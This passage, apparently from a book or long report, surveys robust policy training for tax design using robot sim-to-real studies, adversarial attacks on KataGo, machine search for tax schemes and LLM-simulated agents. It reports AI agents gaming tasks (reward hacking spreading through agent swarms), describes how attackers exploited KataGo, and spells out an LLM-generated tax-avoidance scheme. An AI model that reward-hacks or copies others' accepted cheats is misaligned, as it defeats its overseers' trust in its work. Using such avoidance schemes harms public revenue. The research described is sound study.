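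Even if a policy passed ten such tests, its probability of passing an eleventh would be unknown. Estimating that probability would require a random sample of what the policy will face, and nobody has a list of possible loopholes to sample from. Testers can include only responses they have thought of, although they can choose some that the policy's designers have not thought of.

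## Evidence from robots and game-playing systems

A controller trained in a simulator eventually has to run a real machine, which has features the simulator lacks, such as slack in the gears, signal delays, and the details of how two surfaces touch. Running the real machine is therefore an out-of-class test that researchers don't have to design. For game-playing programs, researchers can train a new opponent against a finished program and see whether it finds weaknesses that the program's training missed.

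### Randomised physics on a real arm

Robots trained on randomised physics have learned to push and pivot objects, walk on legs and solve a Rubik's cube with one hand. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, count OpenAI's work on controlling a robot hand among the approach's biggest successes. But they suspected that published reports understate how much engineers tune the simulator for each task, so they limited the tuning and compared several training methods on a real seven-jointed arm.

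The arm had to reach a point to within a centimetre, push a puck to a goal, and tilt a plate so that a puck slid to a goal without falling off. All training took place in simulation. Some controllers trained in a single simulator that the researchers had fitted to the arm. Others trained with randomised parameters, including masses, friction, motor settings and delays, which required ranges for 31 to 67 parameters, depending on the task. A third group trained in the fitted simulator while random forces pushed on the joints and objects at every step, which required only 7 to 13 settings.

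For controllers without memory, the results were:

| Training | Reaching, simulation | Reaching, real arm | Pushing, simulation | Pushing, real arm | Puck fell off plate, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted simulator | 100% | 19% | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| Randomised parameters | 99% | 62% | 55% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 100% | 86% | 100% | 81% | 57% |

The controller trained in one simulator succeeded in every attempt there, but in only 4 of 21 attempts at reaching with the real arm. Training with randomised simulator parameters raised that to 13. Randomisation therefore protected the controller in a world that none of the simulators matched exactly, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from covering parameter values that the single simulator had wrong and how much from coping with effects that no parameter describes.

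The researchers also used the real arm to help choose the ranges. They ran a fixed routine on it several times and adjusted the ranges until the simulated movements varied about as much as the real ones. They allowed themselves up to two further adjustments after seeing how the trained controllers performed. A tax designer can similarly adjust a simulator to match past records, but those records cover only responses to past taxes.

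### Whether crude noise covers more than varied parameters

Training with random forces worked better than training with randomised parameters in both tasks that the arm could mostly manage. At reaching, random forces led to 18 successes in 21 attempts, compared with 13 for randomised parameters. If the attempts are independent, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in six. At pushing, the counts were 17 and 7, a difference too large to put down to chance. But the controller trained on randomised parameters succeeded at pushing only 55% of the time in its own simulations, so it had not fully learned the task before it was tested on the real arm. Random forces may have worked better partly because they made the training problem easier.

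The advantage also disappeared when the controllers had memory. Random forces then led to success rates of 10% at reaching and 38% at pushing, compared with 14% and 33% for randomised parameters. Valassakis and colleagues found no clear winner overall, and concluded that random forces worked at least as well as randomised parameters and took hours instead of days to tune.

Crude noise might help with missing mechanisms because a push on a joint can imitate the immediate effect of a worn bearing, a loose gear or a knock to the table, without the modeller having to name the cause. The controller learns to recover whenever the arm is out of position, whereas varying the friction teaches it only about the effects of friction.

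However, the forces in this experiment averaged zero, and the simulator drew them afresh at each step. They could not reproduce a steady push in one direction, which is more like the loss of revenue from a tax loophole. If the designer in the earlier tax example trained with random revenue shocks that averaged zero, the average revenue from every tax rate would stay the same. The designer would still choose a rate of about 78%, at which everyone relabels their income. To lead the designer to a safer rate, the shocks would have to reduce revenue, and reduce it more at high rates. A modeller who knew to add such shocks would already suspect something like relabelling.

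Training with random forces also had a drawback in the sliding task. The controller trained this way got the puck to the goal once in seven attempts but dropped it four times, while the controller trained on randomised parameters did neither. Which controller is better depends on how bad a drop is. For a government, the equivalent of a drop might be a year in which most of its revenue disappears.

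The results for controllers with memory are a reason for caution about adaptive tax policies. With randomised parameters, controllers with and without memory both succeeded at the reaching task 99% of the time in simulation, but on the real arm memory cut the success rate from 62% to 14%. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that the attempts may have been too short for the controller to learn about its surroundings, or that the networks needed more tuning. Another possible explanation is that a controller with memory learns to infer which simulator it is in, and this inference fails on the real arm because the arm matches none of them. The theorems on randomised training rely on this kind of inference. If it caused the drop, the same process that makes adaptation useful within the model class can make it harmful when the real system lies outside that class.

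### Measuring the system instead of varying it

A team with limited access to the real system could spend it on measuring the parameters and then train on a narrow range. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two strategies on a simulated pendulum. A second simulation, with a hidden mass of 2.0 and a hidden length of 1.5, played the part of the real one. Before any measurement, the engineer's guess was 1.0 for both. Scores were negative, and higher was better:

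| Trial runs on the "real" pendulum | Range used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The guess alone | −771 |
| None | Guess ± 50% | −764 |
| None | 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters | −749 |
| 10 | The estimate alone | −344 |
| 50 | The estimate alone | −337 |

Ten trial runs removed most of the loss. After those runs, training on a range of ±50% around the estimate lowered the score by 165 to 198 points compared with training on the estimate alone.

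The second row is not a fair test of variety, because a band of 50% around a guess of 1.0 stops at 1.5 and the true mass was 2.0. For this reason, Rizvi and Tomar also tested the range from 0.3 to 3.0, which contains the truth. It did no better than the other ranges, within the margin of error. A model class can therefore contain the real system and still produce a poor policy. Their explanation is that a single policy for every plausible pendulum is mediocre on each, though they note that the wide range may also have needed longer training. When they moved the hidden pendulum further from the guess, some variety did help without data.

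They also say that the experiment does not settle the question for structural differences. The training simulator used the same equations as the hidden pendulum, so measuring the pendulum's mass and length could remove almost all the error. They write that the main errors in real robots come from effects such as unmodelled friction and contact, which no choice of mass and length can reproduce, and they expect variety in training to help more there. For tax policy, the experiment supports measuring how strongly people respond before training on a wide range of guesses. It does not suggest that measuring that response better would reveal relabelling.

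### Opponents that look for weaknesses

Unlike random disturbances, an adversary seeks out a controller's weak points. Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, showed why a single adversary may not be enough. They imagine a robot learning to walk east while an opponent chooses a wind from the north or the south. If the opponent settles on north, the robot learns to lean north, so it handles that opponent perfectly but may fall over when the wind drops or changes direction. With several opponents, one of them has a reason to choose a south wind if the robot leans north, so the robot has to learn to walk carefully.

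The experiments used three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. An opponent added its own commands to the robot's motor commands, up to a quarter of the robot's own range, and its reward was the negative of the robot's. In the population version, each run used one opponent drawn at random from three or five, all of which learned alongside the robot.

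The researchers then swapped opponents between separate training runs. Robots that had trained against a single opponent did well against it but very badly against the opponents from other runs, while robots that had trained against three did well against nearly all of them. The scores at the end of training with one opponent were therefore misleading.

In another test they changed the friction of the robots' body parts, giving some parts the highest value and the rest the lowest. They averaged the rewards over eight such combinations for the Hopper and ran similar tests for the other robots:

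| Training | Hopper | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One opponent | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three opponents | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five opponents | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Randomised friction and mass | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

The opponents could change only the motor commands, and Vinitsky and colleagues think it likely that no opponent could have reproduced these changes in friction. The test therefore shows protection carrying over from one known type of disturbance to another, which supports Agrawal and colleagues' similar finding in an economic simulator. But the benefit varied widely. Training with three opponents more than tripled the Hopper's reward but improved the Ant's by only 12.5%, hardly more than training with one did. The Hopper's results were best with about three opponents and tended to decline with more, possibly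 because each opponent then had less training.

Randomised training worked best for the Hopper and the Ant, but for the Half Cheetah it did 35% worse than training with no disturbance. The controller had learned to do well at low friction by giving up performance at higher friction. When the researchers moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, randomised training became the best method for the Half Cheetah too. Training for a good average can therefore lead to poor performance in part of the range, and which part depends on where the modeller sets the limits.

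The swapped opponents had learned to disturb other robots, so a harder test is to freeze a finished policy and train a new opponent to beat it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test for a two-player game. Its population methods, League and PSRO (policy-space response oracles), train each player against a varied pool of opponents. Almost all the resulting policies were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

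### Defending Go programs

The most thorough tests of this kind come from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a leading open-source program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat the attacker. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. One of the researchers learned to do this without a computer's help and defeated several superhuman programs.

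Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences against this "cyclic" attack. KataGo's developer had already begun starting up to a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from hand-picked cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved KataGo. They also trained a new Go program that used a transformer, in case the weakness came from the convolutional networks that Go programs normally use, which combine information from small patches of the board.

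The first two defences worked against the attacks they were meant to stop. The network trained on hand-picked positions never lost to the original attacker, and the final network from the nine rounds lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. Newly trained attackers did much better. The table shows how often they won, by the number of search steps KataGo or the new program could use per move. KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 steps.

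| Defence | New attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-picked positions (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
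| Nine rounds | Attacker with a separate history | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker with a separate history | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research group FAR.AI. The defences helped somewhat, since the attacker with a separate history won only 4% of games when KataGo searched more deeply. But at the lower search setting that attacker won 81%, using less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended network.

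Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. The differences seem slight to human players, and the same simple defence works against all of them, but KataGo's training on some versions did not carry over reliably to others. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that cyclic fights can differ in the size of the ring, the stones inside it, the groups around it and much else, so there are an enormous number of combinations. Cyclic fights are also rare in ordinary practice games. Each attacker probably learns only one or two combinations that work, so training against it gives KataGo little protection against the rest.

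In the "gift" attack, which was a new kind, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids this. KataGo's developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The rule almost never affects the result of a game, so practice games do little to train the network to recognise when it does.

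These results are for programs from 2024 and earlier. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed transformer layers with convolutional ones and reduced the original attacker's chance of success from 70% to 24%, as measured on 24 of its games. That is a clear improvement against a known attack, but those games don't show how the network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo adopted a transformer design in mid-2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a Go analysis service, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published a test of the new networks against newly trained attackers. Tseng and colleagues had hoped that methods such as PSRO would discover cyclic attacks during training and remove the weakness. The results in *Reinforcement Learning* are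 discouraging, though they come from a different game.

### How far taxpayers resemble physics or opponents

The robot experiments probably make varied training look safer than it would be for tax policy. A real arm differs from its simulators in many ways, but those differences are not concentrated where the controller is weakest. Taxpayers have a reason to look for weaknesses, and one who finds a profitable scheme can share it with others. A tax policy that tolerates many accidental errors in its models may therefore still fail when people deliberately exploit one for profit.

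The Go experiments can exaggerate the danger for tax policy because the attacker gains exactly what KataGo loses, whereas taxpayers want to keep more money and reduce revenue only as a side effect. Someone who wanted only to reduce revenue would stop working, and almost nobody does that.

The earlier tax example shows how confusing the two motives can reduce revenue. Self-interested people in that example relabel their income, and pay 20% on it, only when the ordinary tax exceeds 35%. A designer who instead assumes that they relabel whenever it reduces revenue will expect relabelling at any tax above 20%, and so will choose 20%, which raises 0.179. A tax of 35% would have raised 0.282 from these self-interested people, so the wrong assumption loses the government 37% of the revenue it could have had.

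But tax avoidance becomes more like Go as it gets cheaper, because the taxpayer's gain gets closer to the government's loss. At a tax rate of two-thirds, each pound that someone relabels costs the government 47p and gains the taxpayer 32p, and the other 15p goes on fees and trouble. If those costs fell to 1p, the taxpayer would gain 46p. The evidence from Go therefore applies better to cheap avoidance than to decisions about how much to work. Zhao and colleagues train against taxpayers who do damage while giving up little of their own payoff, which is a reasonable compromise between the two cases.

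Go is in one respect an easier case than taxation, because its set of possible actions is completely specified. Every attack on KataGo used ordinary legal moves that could in principle have come up in its practice games, yet worst-case training still failed to find the worst case. A tax designer faces the same difficulty, and taxpayers may also respond in ways that none of the models contains.

However, a tax schedule is much simpler than KataGo. Attackers exploited errors that KataGo's large network makes in rare positions, and a flat tax of 35% has no such hidden errors. Its weak points are mainly where the law treats similar kinds of income differently, and people can look for those directly. The comparison with KataGo fits better when a neural network keeps revising tax rates in response to what people do, because the network could also make errors when people behave unusually.

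In the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist known attacks also took only one-eighteenth of the computing power used to find them. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a program while an attacker is still learning to exploit it, and a government that monitors its revenue can try something similar. A government can also change its rules, whereas KataGo's defenders could not change the rules of Go. A legislature that discovers relabelling can tax the relabelled income at the ordinary rate.

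## Populations that can invent responses

A legislature could close a loophole before anyone used it if it could first test its taxes on a population that looks for loopholes. That population might be programs that search for tax schemes, simulated taxpayers that reason in words, or people. All three have behaved in ways that a test's designers did not write down in advance, usually by combining actions that the designers had specified.

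### Searching for schemes in encoded law

Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, evolved tax schemes and audit rules against each other in a program called STEALTH. Their test case was iBOB, a known American scheme for selling property without paying tax on the gain. The taxable gain on a sale is the price minus the *basis*, which is normally what the owner paid. In their example, Mr Jones owns most of a hotel through two layers of partnerships. If the lower partnership sold the hotel for $200, his share of the price would be $198 and his share of the basis $119, so he would owe tax on a gain of $79. To avoid this tax, a family trust that he also controls buys the upper partnership's stake in the lower one before the hotel is sold. The trust pays with a promissory note for $198 that it never intends to honour. The law lets the basis rise to the price paid, so the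 sale of the hotel produces no taxable gain.

STEALTH stores a scheme as a list of whole numbers, and a grammar turns the numbers into transactions. Each transaction names two parties and the assets they swap. If there are five possible parties, the number 11 selects the party in position 1, counting from 0, because 11 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 1. A simulator carries out the transactions in order, checks that each party owns what it hands over, adjusts the basis and calculates the tax.

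An audit rule is a list of suspicious events, such as a sale between linked partnerships, with weights that add up to 1. If event $i$ has weight $a_i$ and occurs $f_i$ times in a scheme, the scheme's audit score is

$$s=\sum_i a_i f_i ,$$

which Hemberg and colleagues interpret as the chance of an audit. A scheme that creates a deductible loss $d$ earns $d(1-s)$, and the audit rule earns the negative of that. For example, a scheme with a loss of 100 and an audit score of 0.3 earns 70.

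Each run had 100 schemes and 100 audit rules and lasted 100 generations. In each generation, the program scored every scheme against half of the audit rules and every rule against half of the schemes. It then kept the better schemes and rules, recombined them, and altered some of their numbers at random.

When the audit rules had no item that could detect iBOB, the scheme emerged in 34% of runs and then took over the population. When the rules had such an item, no scheme outpaced them. In a third experiment, every rule had to give one event a weight of zero, to represent an agency with limited staff. This produced a cycle in which a scheme that used the ignored event spread quickly, the audit rules adapted more slowly, and another scheme replaced it.

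STEALTH comes closer to real avoidance than a simulated worker who can choose only her hours, because it assembled iBOB without a description to copy. But its grammar contains five parties and ten assets (counting each amount of cash or debt separately), which allows 2,500 possible transactions. iBOB requires two of them, and none creates a new company. The audit rules are similarly limited, since evolution can shift weight between the listed events but cannot add new ones. Hemberg and colleagues acknowledge that the search needed a restricted grammar to succeed. Even then, about two-thirds of the runs missed the two-step scheme when no auditor was looking for it. The researchers expected longer runs to find it.

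Bhattacharya (2025), in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, replaced the evolving number lists with two language models, one that proposes transactions and one that writes patterns for detecting avoidance. The model that proposes transactions consistently found iBOB and variants more effective than those previously known. The variants are the more interesting result because the model's training data may have included descriptions of iBOB. The thesis still concentrates on schemes like iBOB within one network of taxpayers and partnerships.

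Simulated tax avoidance by multinational companies also depends on what the program encodes. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, object that earlier tax simulations, including the AI Economist, "exclude the possibility of clever non-compliance strategies". In their own program, a company can only create a subsidiary, license a patent to it, or transfer the patent. The company sells in four countries, where its revenue is fixed, and can also use Bermuda as a tax haven. The program samples many corporate structures that earn the same revenue and sorts them by profit after tax.

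Profits fell in steps from one group of structures to the next, whereas they would have been nearly equal if the law treated the structures alike. The most profitable group relied on two provisions of Dutch tax law that together form the "Dutch sandwich", an arrangement that companies used to pass profits through the Netherlands to a tax haven. This method is useful for detecting loopholes because it requires no prior description of the scheme. However, Fratrič and colleagues had chosen which laws to translate into code, including the Dutch provisions, and the program could not have found a loophole in a law that they left out.

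### Searching the text of the law

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022) say in *Shelter Check* that translating all of American tax law into code by hand would be prohibitively expensive. The tax code has about 1.7 million words, and the Treasury's regulations have another 11 million. *Shelter Check* instead proposes software that would read the original text and look for combinations of provisions that reduce tax. Congress could run a bill through it before voting, and a judge could use it to check a draft opinion.

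Checking a new provision is much easier than searching the existing law. Suppose there are 100,000 rules and rulings and every scheme combines two of them. A new provision adds 100,000 pairs to check, while the existing rules and rulings form about 5 billion. The proposal leaves out fraud, such as lying about income, because fraud does not depend on a clever reading of the law. It relies on lawyers to review whatever the software finds. Blair-Stanek and colleagues thought missed schemes would be more dangerous than false alarms, since lawyers are good at dismissing an implausible scheme but bad at foreseeing a new one.

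Three years later, they tested two language models on this task in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). They wrote up 36 known schemes, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to construct and verify. For each one, they gave the models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a scheme. An expert gave full marks to any scheme that worked legally and commercially, whether or not it matched the known one. OpenAI's o1-preview earned full marks on 11 of the 36 tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on 7. Both models date from 2024, so current models would probably score far higher.

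One of o1-preview's schemes appears to be new. The taxpayer holds the largest share of a common trust fund, a pool of money that a bank manages for several clients. The fund makes two opposite bets, so one loses whatever the other gains. It closes the losing bet first and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer. The other clients then add money, which increases their shares. Later in the same year, the fund closes the winning bet and passes most of the gain to them. In an invented example, one bet loses 100, the other gains 100, and the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 30% between the two closings. She deducts a loss of 90 and pays tax on a gain of 30, although the two bets together made no loss.

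This is the clearest case here of a machine producing an action that nobody had listed. The model wrote its steps in ordinary language and could describe any transaction. Human experts had narrowed the problem, though, by choosing the taxpayer's circumstances and cutting the legal texts down to the relevant parts. *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), a later article by the same researchers for tax lawyers, calls the scheme "probably a loser in court". Such a scheme can still cost the treasury money if the tax authority does not notice it.

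The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each of the 36 known schemes so that none would work. OpenAI's o3 still rated 12 of them viable, Google's Gemini 2.5 rated 14, and Anthropic's Claude 4 rated 20. The models' grades for complete schemes also agreed poorly with the expert's.

A program with encoded law can calculate how a scheme affects tax revenue, but only for transactions in its code. A language model that reads the law can propose transactions that nobody encoded, but someone has to work out separately whether they succeed and how much tax revenue they cost.

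### Using a discovered scheme in training

Once a search has found a scheme, a policy designer can add it to every behavioural model and treat what remains unknown about it as a parameter. In the earlier flat-tax example, the government taxes relabelled income at 20%, and people relabel when the ordinary tax exceeds 20% plus the share of income that relabelling uses up. Suppose a search reveals relabelling, and the designer guesses that it uses up between 10% and 20% of income. Worst-case training then picks a tax of 30%, at which nobody relabels if the guess is right. The guaranteed revenue is $0.3\times0.7^{0.5}=0.251$.

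If relabelling really uses up 15% of income, the government collects 0.251, compared with 0.282 at the best possible rate and 0.161 at the two-thirds tax that worst-case training produced when it did not include relabelling. So worst-case training can deal well with uncertainty about a response once someone has identified it. If the designer had been certain that the cost was 15% when it was actually 10%, the resulting tax of 35% would have raised only 0.167.

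This combination is probably the best use of the search programs, but it covers only schemes the search has found. It also leaves out responses that don't depend on the wording of the law, such as people saving more because they see a new tax as a sign of trouble.

### Simulated taxpayers that reason in words

Language models might supply some of those other responses. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argue that agents built from them are less susceptible to the Lucas critique than conventional simulated agents. A conventional agent follows rules that the modeller wrote, which may stop being accurate when policy changes. A language model has learned from a large amount of text in which people discuss prices, jobs and bargains, so if a researcher describes a new policy to it, it can reason about the new circumstances instead of applying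 a fixed rule.

The argument is somewhat convincing for changes in expectations. A driver simulated by a language model might take a new fuel tax as a sign of economic trouble, as the drivers do in Castañeda and Guerrero's example. Nobody would have to program this response, because the model was trained on many accounts of people reacting to news in this way.

The paper's closest thing to a policy test is a simulation of a minimum wage. Horton had earlier run a field experiment in an online labour market, in which employers facing a minimum wage hired about as many people as before but chose more productive ones. In the simulation, he and his co-authors asked 43 language models to choose between two applicants for a dishwasher job. One had a year of experience and asked for $12 to $17 an hour, depending on the case, and the other had no experience and asked for $13. In half of the cases,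 a minimum wage of $15 raised any lower request to $15. The minimum wage increased the hired applicant's average experience by about one month, or by about three months if the prompt also mentioned that the typical wage was $12.

The simulated effect has the same direction as the one in the field experiment, but the simulation hardly tests whether the models can reason about a new policy. The prompt did not mention the minimum wage and gave the models only the two applicants' wage requests. An employer with a fixed rule would also have hired the experienced applicant more often. Suppose that it hires her whenever she asks for at most $1 more than the other applicant. Without the minimum wage, it hires her at three of the six wages she might request. With it, the other applicant's request rises to $15, and the employer hires her in five of the six cases. The prompt also told the models that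 they had to fill the job, so they could not respond by hiring nobody, the response that opponents of minimum wages worry about most.

Horton and colleagues discuss, as a possible objection, a language model that other researchers trained on taxi journeys in New York. The model predicted routes between new pairs of street corners very accurately, but the map implicit in its predictions left out some streets and included others that do not exist. Its predictions became much less accurate when the researchers introduced detours. This resembles Lucas's complaint about econometric models, because accuracy under the old conditions did not reveal that the model would fail under new ones. Horton and colleagues reply that a model with clear instructions and up-to-date information about its surroundings can manage without a complete map. That is plausible for navigation, but a researcher who gives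 simulated taxpayers clear instructions for responding to a tax is again writing the rules for their behaviour.

They acknowledge the limits of what is known about these agents' accuracy. Language models have predicted people's answers in surveys and experiments that were not in their training data, but two of the largest demonstrations concern laboratory psychology and digital marketing, which online text covers thoroughly. Without a correct causal model, they write, "no statistical procedure can, ex ante, guarantee performance in novel settings". They recommend first checking the agents against human data from a related setting. For a new tax, that data would come from responses to older taxes, so the check could miss a response that only the new tax provokes.

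### What the simulator accepts as an action

A language model may think of an unlisted response but be unable to carry it out. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated up to 100 workers, each a language model with a short biography. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur who regarded higher taxes as a punishment for success. Another language model set the tax rates and tried to raise the workers' welfare, giving extra weight to those with low incomes. With seven tax brackets, its taxes raised simulated welfare by 93% over the American federal schedule. A grid search over tax rates raised it by 114%.

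The workers had biographies, but they answered each prompt with only a number of hours to work per week, from 0 to 100, so an entrepreneur who thought of setting up a company could not have done so. Some prompts also included instructions on how to interpret experience, for example that workers should work more if working less had reduced their well-being. Much of their adaptation to taxes may therefore reflect these instructions more than reasoning about the policy.

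In one version of the simulation, workers voted each year on whether to replace the planner. Karten and colleagues claim that voting makes the simulation less exposed to the Lucas critique because the rules can change along with the economy. Elections do let a society remove a tax after it has turned out badly. But Lucas asked whether anyone can predict how people will behave under a rule they have not yet lived with, and elections do not make those predictions more accurate. A test of the claim would compare forecasts for a new tax in simulations with and without voting, and the main experiments do not include one.

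The experiments produced political behaviour that nobody had programmed. In a society of three workers, two kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose or fell with the quality of the new planner's taxes.

The agents could invent policies that the simulator had no way to carry out. One candidate's election platform promised changes to a payroll tax credit for start-ups as well as new tax rates. The planner's only listed action was to change the rates in the seven brackets, by at most 20 percentage points each. The payroll tax promise might still win votes, even though the planner could not act on it.

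In *Investigating Tax Evasion Emergence Using Dual Large Language Model and Deep Reinforcement Learning Powered Agent-based Simulation*, Lazebnik and Shami (2025) let undeclared economic activity arise without telling the agents that evasion was possible. When it arose and how far it went depended on the agents' personalities, the probability of enforcement and how efficiently the government provided public services. This is better evidence of invention than a simulation that lists evasion as an available action. But a simulation can record evasion only if its accounts distinguish declared from undeclared activity, so the designers had to make evasion possible even though they did not suggest it to the agents.

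### Responses that spread

A simulation that includes every possible action can still miss how people influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated on a task when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

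If a designer studied these agents one at a time and built a simulation from the results, the simulation would predict very little cheating in a group of any size, because it would have no parameter for what an agent's neighbours do. If half of the agents in a network have a cheating neighbour, Vaid's two rates imply that 23% of all agents cheat. Varying each agent's honesty in the simulation could reproduce that total but not how cheating grows from a few cases, so the designer could not use it to judge how quickly to act.

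The experiments studied AI agents that cheat on assigned tasks. People who hear about a tax scheme may be slower or more reluctant to copy it, and they face penalties that the agents did not. The finding applies more directly to markets where AI agents trade for their owners, because a trick that one agent discovers could spread quickly to the others. For human taxpayers, it is mainly a reason to include imitation in the simulation and to vary its strength.

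### Trials with people

People bring motives and habits that no programmer has to supply. In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested the AI Economist on American participants recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games of a version of Gather-Trade-Build, one under each of four policies in random order: no taxes, the federal schedule, the Saez formula's taxes and a schedule that the AI Economist had learned from simulated workers. Participants received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10, depending on how well they played.

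The researchers had to change the game for human players. They removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was easy enough to use. Moving and gathering no longer required any labour, and building a house cost 50% more. People also produced less than the AI agents had, so few would have earned enough to reach the upper tax brackets. The researchers therefore divided the brackets' income thresholds by three. The tax rates needed no retraining, but the researchers had to measure how much real people produced before the policy could work as intended.

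The results come from two batches of games:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 57 | 68 |
| Games analysed | 51 | 60 |
| Participants in the analysed games | 58 | 51 |
| Measure | Equality times total income | Average well-being, weighted towards the poor |
| AI taxes compared with no taxes | Significantly better | Significantly better |
| AI taxes compared with federal and Saez taxes | About equal | Significantly better |

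These results are encouraging for a policy trained entirely on simulated workers. However, each group in the second batch played under all four policies, so the 68 games came from only 17 groups. The researchers also chose the schedule from several that had done well in simulation, and they report that planners with more random behaviour transferred less well. This choice may therefore have drawn on earlier trials with people, which would make the test somewhat less independent than it looks.

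Some participants blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners of the map, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the lack of trading, since workers who can sell materials to their neighbours have less reason to obstruct them, and partly to a common human intuition that hoarding resources is beneficial.

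Blocking used only moves that the game allowed, and the simulated workers could have blocked each other too. Like the attacks on KataGo, it shows that training can miss responses even when every action they require is available. The AI Economist's taxes performed well despite the blocking, at least in the games that the researchers analysed. They excluded the 14 games in which players earned fewer than 1,000 coins in total, because connection problems had disrupted some games. But severe blocking also reduces production, so this filter may have removed some of the games in which people responded most unexpectedly.

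Other features of the trial made inventive responses less likely. The screen showed participants how many more houses they could profitably build in the current tax year, which steered them towards the behaviour the simulation assumed. The instructions told them not to communicate, so players could not share any tricks they found. The game also offered no way to hide income or set up a company. Real taxpayers, by contrast, have months to think, can pay for advice and can talk to anyone.

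*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster et al., 2022) used people's play in an online investment game to train a redistribution rule. Players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and the rule determined who got the proceeds. The researchers recorded people playing, trained simulated players to imitate them, and used the simulated players to train a rule that would win a majority vote. New participants then tried both this rule and rules designed by humans, and most voted for the AI's rule. It reduced the initial inequality and penalised people who contributed little.

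Imitating recorded players is clearly open to Lucas's objection, because the new rule may change how people play. Testing the rule on new participants addresses this directly, and the researchers can add the new records to the training data and repeat the process. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour on a common pool resource problem* (Koster and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same approach to a shared resource that runs out unless people give something back. With human players, the AI's rule sustained the resource better than the standard rules did. After studying how it worked, the researchers wrote a simpler, similar rule, which players liked more.

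These successes show that a policy trained on simulated players can work for real players when the simulation and the trial offer the same choices. In both of Koster's games, a player's main decision was how much to contribute. Nobody could refuse to play, start a rival fund or agree on a private side payment, so the trials could not test whether the AI's rule would still work if players responded in these ways.

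A more open trial could let participants propose moves that are not in the game and have a referee decide what happens, as some military war games do. A participant could then announce that she was setting up a company, and others could copy her. But the referee would have to decide how much the company costs to run, and the result may depend mostly on that decision, as it did in the flat-tax example.

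## New avoidance channels in the tax record

When taxpayers respond to a real reform by setting up companies, lawyers and accountants set the price and tax returns record what happens to revenue, so nobody has to judge either one. Past reforms can therefore show what kinds of response a designer's models would have left out, and whether a wider range of parameters would have helped.

### An elasticity that changes with the law

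Tax forecasters usually sum up people's responses in one number, the *elasticity of taxable income*. This is the percentage change in the income people report when the share they keep of each extra pound rises by 1%. With a tax rate $t$ and reported income $I$,

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1-t}{I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial(1-t)}.$$

When a tax rises from 40% to 50%, the share people keep falls by a sixth, so an elasticity of 0.35 means they report about 6% less income. The exponent $e$ in the earlier flat-tax example is an elasticity of this kind.

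The elasticity of taxable income is appealing because it covers every kind of response at once, as Kopczuk (2025) explains in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*. When taxable income falls by a pound, the treasury loses the same tax whether the taxpayer worked less or hired an accountant. This seems to avoid the problem of unlisted responses, since a designer who knows the elasticity doesn't need to know what people did.

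It works only if the missing pound has really gone. An owner who takes income off her personal return may report it through a company instead, or in another year. Total revenue is then

$$R(t)=t\,I(t)+O(t),$$

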